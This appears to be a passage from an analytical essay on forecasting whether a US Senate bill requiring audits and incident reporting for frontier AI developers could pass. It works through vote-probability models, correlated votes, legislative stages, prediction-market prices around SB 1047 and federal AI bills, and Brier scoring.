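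The reminder provides evidence about the 30 organisations that answered because of it, but the figure for the other 40 still depends on the assumption that the trend continues. Heckman's model depends on a similar assumption, usually that the unmeasured influences follow a normal curve. Without a reminder or something like it, the correction relies almost entirely on that assumption.

Without an experiment, it is hard to find a variable that affects whether an organisation speaks but not what it wants. Having a press officer makes an organisation more likely to speak, but organisations that have one may also be richer and closer to industry, which could affect what they want. Whether a hearing happens to clash with an organisation's annual conference would be a better variable.

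Interest groups pose a further difficulty because researchers usually have no data about a group that ignores their questionnaire. In *Using Auxiliary Data to Estimate Selection Bias Models*, Boehmke (2003) proposed a method for this situation when the outcome is a choice rather than a quantity. It uses a small amount of outside information to estimate who responds, then holds those estimates fixed while estimating the opinion or behaviour of interest. He tested it on simulated data and used it to study which interest groups would support ballot initiatives (proposed laws that go directly to voters).

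An analyst studying AI could borrow the idea by using a register of lobbyists. If 20% of the companies and 50% of the charities on the register had answered a questionnaire, the analyst would know that companies were underrepresented in the answers. But the register wouldn't show whether the silent companies disagreed with those that answered, so the analyst would still need an exclusion restriction. These models also need large samples, so they can do little with five AI developers.

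### The Senate of January 2027

The example here is a bill that would require frontier model developers to undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. It would have to be a new bill, because all pending bills expire with the current Congress. The group is the 100 senators who will sit from January 2027. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats or independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans. Most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), because a minority can otherwise block it with a filibuster. If all 56 voted for the bill, it would still need four Republicans.

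Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, the budget procedure that Republicans used for the 2025 moratorium. But the Byrd Rule limits "extraneous" provisions in reconciliation bills (Good Judgment Open, *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation*, 2025), and an audit rule has little to do with the budget.

Several senators have signalled their views on related measures. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has released a framework of six principles (National Law Review). John Hickenlooper described his priorities in an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November, which also quoted Ted Cruz. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent a letter (Solender), and John Kennedy (Everett and Gold) and Bernie Sanders (Crowell & Moring) each have a bill.

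| Senator | Signal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell (Democrat) | Wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and incident reporting | How much pre-emption she would accept |
| Hickenlooper (Democrat) | Wants "robust" third-party evaluation | Which text he would support |
| Sanders (independent) | Sponsors a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists | Whether he would settle for audits |
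| Hawley (Republican) | Wants a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems | Whether private auditors would satisfy him |
| Kennedy (Republican) | Sponsors a bill for a "kill switch" controlled by companies | Whether he wants audits at all |
| Cruz (Republican) | Hopes for "common ground" on catastrophic risk | Nearly everything about the text |

Three Republicans who want some kind of federal action may not all vote for this bill. The Democrats' votes are uncertain too. According to the National Law Review, Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ over licensing, liability and taxation, and some want to require AI companies to have a federal charter, as banks do.

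There is also no good similar vote to start from, since the vote on the moratorium was too lopsided and the September 2026 talks stalled. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each Democrat has a 95% chance of voting for the bill and each Republican a 10% chance. The expected number of votes is

56 × 0.95 + 44 × 0.10 = 57.6.

If senators decide independently, the standard deviation is about 2.6 votes. The bill would then have an over 99% chance of getting at least 51 votes, but only about a 23% chance of getting the 60 it needs to pass.

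### Why votes move together

Senators do not decide independently. Suppose each Republican has a 2% chance of supporting the bill if the president attacks it and an 18% chance if he doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 10%, so the expected number of votes remains 57.6. But the bill has almost no chance of reaching 60 votes in the first case and about a 70% chance in the second, or about 35% overall.

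| Chance per Democrat | Chance per Republican | Expected votes | Chance of at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10%, independent | 57.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 2% or 18%, equal odds | 57.6 | 35% |
| 90% | 10%, independent | 54.8 | 6% |
| 95% | 20%, independent | 62.0 | 79% |
| 95% | 12% or 28%, equal odds | 62.0 | 66% |

These figures use a normal approximation. The correlation between any two Republicans' votes in the second row is only 0.07, which would be hard to notice in their voting records, yet it increases the chance of success by half. Shared influences spread the possible totals further apart. This raises the chance of passing for a bill that is expected to fall short, and lowers it for one that is expected to pass, as the last two rows show.

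In the third row, each Democrat's chance of voting yes drops by five points, and the bill's chance of reaching 60 votes falls from 23% to 6%. An analyst who spent all their time on a few undecided Republicans could miss how much the result depends on the Democrats.

A president's position can shift many votes together. Utah's HB 286, for example, died after a single White House letter. Party leaders can also press many members at once, and a serious AI incident would reach all 100 senators on the same day. Some Republicans may be waiting for others to take a position first.

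The analyst's own mistakes have the same effect. If 10% is the wrong figure for Republicans, it is wrong for all 44 of them. Calculating the total under several plausible sets of assumptions is therefore better than reporting one figure to the nearest percentage point.

### From 60 votes to a law

A bill with 60 likely votes still has to be scheduled for a vote. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised through a spokeswoman to make AI "a top priority". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that AI bills with bipartisan support failed when he last led the Senate, including bills on deceptive election material and high-risk systems. They partly blame his closed-door meetings, while Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

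The House must then pass the same text. Sports Illustrated's *Protect College Sports Bill Not Expected to Get Through House on Kalshi* describes a college sports bill that the Senate passed by 77 votes to 22. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi still gave it only about an even chance of becoming law in 2026, because House Republicans objected to parts of it.

Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. With the illustrative figures, the chance of 67 Senate votes is well under 0.1% if senators decide independently and about 2% if Republicans' chances move together.

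To estimate a bill's chance of becoming law, the analyst needs the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of getting a Senate vote, a 35% chance of reaching 60 votes if it gets one, an 80% chance that the House passes the same text and a 25% chance that Trump signs it. Multiplying these gives about 4%. But the 25% is an average over cases where Trump attacks the bill and cases where he doesn't, and the bill reaches 60 votes almost only when he doesn't. If there is a 50% chance that he attacks it, and he would sign half the time when he doesn't and never when he does, his chance of signing a bill that has reached 60 votes is about 50%. The bill's overall chance is then about 8%.

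Amendments also change the estimate. Pre-emption of state laws might attract Republicans and drive away Democrats. A clause that raised every Republican's chance of voting for the bill by 10 points would add 4.4 expected votes, but that gain would disappear if the clause also lowered every Democrat's chance by about 8 points. The FRONTIER Act's successor could gain or lose votes overall, but it is too early to estimate its support without the full text, which Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan's office had not released.

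The bill could also pass as part of a larger one. The National Law Review suggests that AI provisions may have to be attached to legislation that Congress can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. In that case a recorded vote would be weak evidence of how many senators wanted the audits.

### Prediction markets as a check

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 if a bill becomes law costs 23 cents, traders as a group give the bill roughly a 23% chance. An analyst whose own estimate is 60% should find out what the traders know or have overlooked.

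SB 1047 provides a test because its outcome is known. On 20 September 2024, ten days before Newsom's deadline, the Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% that he would sign the bill and 6% that it would become law without his signature. Related questions on the same site put its chance of becoming law between 23% and 26%. The traders correctly favoured a veto, even though balanced polls had found about 60% of voters in favour of the bill and both houses had passed it. They were predicting one man's decision, so their odds did not measure how many people supported the bill.

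An analyst testing a prediction market's accuracy needs a price from before the decision, because the final price may reflect a result traders already know. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* records a Polymarket market with 519 traders, in which the last trades put the bill's chance at 0.1%. The market's rules kept it open after a veto, so those traders probably already knew the result.

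Manifold uses play money, and not everyone trades to express a forecast. In the forum discussion about the veto, one participant put its chance at about 60% but described their Manifold position as largely "an emotional hedge". Such a trader bets on the outcome they fear, so that they win something if it happens. If many of a bill's supporters do this, the price will understate the bill's chances.

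Markets on federal legislation have been much less useful. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows a Polymarket contract at 30% in May 2026, with only about $1,900 available to trade against. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that the price fell seven points in one day that month, to 23%, on a listed volume of $151.51. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* records a price of 9% by 3 June. One person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price that far.

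The contract's wording is a bigger problem. The contract pays out if a new federal law forbids certain AI systems, restricts their training, bars certain uses or requires human oversight. A ban on AI in one kind of customer service could count, while a law requiring only outside audits and incident reports might not. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a similar Kalshi contract at 32% in March, but Kalshi's contract leaves out human oversight and includes restrictions on language models from abroad. The two prices don't measure the same thing, and both contracts expire before the new Congress has passed anything.

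In September 2025, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, listed a related forecast covering nearly the right period. It gave a 35% chance that the federal government would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. An executive order or agency regulation would also count, so the implied chance of a law must be lower than 35%.

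The people who know most about a bill's votes are often barred from prediction markets. The Senate barred its members, officers and staff on 30 April 2026, and the House had tried to adopt the same rule but had not succeeded (Can We Still Govern?, *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda*). A senator's aide with a private whip count could make a market's price more accurate by trading on it, but would be profiting from confidential information. Some insiders may trade anyway, because users can do so without publicly revealing their identities (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). Outsiders then can't tell whether a sudden price move reflects a whip count or a guess.

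### Scoring the estimate

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. SB 1047 was vetoed, so Manifold's 23% forecast that it would become law scores 0.05. A forecast of 85%, based on the usual veto rate of 15%, scores 0.72.

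Getting one bill right doesn't show that a forecaster is good, because a careless forecaster would often get it right too. Forecasting each senator's vote gives 100 results to score, but the analyst should compare the score with that of a simple alternative. Suppose all 56 Democrats and five Republicans vote for the audit bill. The illustrative forecasts of 95% for Democrats and 10% for Republicans would average a Brier score of 0.046. Predicting that everyone will vote with their party would score 0.050, so nearly all of the apparent accuracy comes from knowing each senator's party. Senators' votes on the same bill are also correlated, so 100 of them are a much weaker test than 100 separate decisions.

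The question has to be precise enough that other people can determine the answer. For example, Good Judgment Open's question about the 2025 moratorium specified the chamber, the type of bill, the provision and the deadline.

A recorded vote can test a forecast of votes but not an estimate of private preferences. Suppose an analyst estimates that 15 Republican senators privately favour the audit bill, but only five vote for it. The estimate may be wrong, or the other ten may have followed their leaders despite favouring the bill. A whip count released years later, or interviews with senators who have since retired, might settle the question. An anonymous survey could test a similar estimate for a company's staff within weeks.
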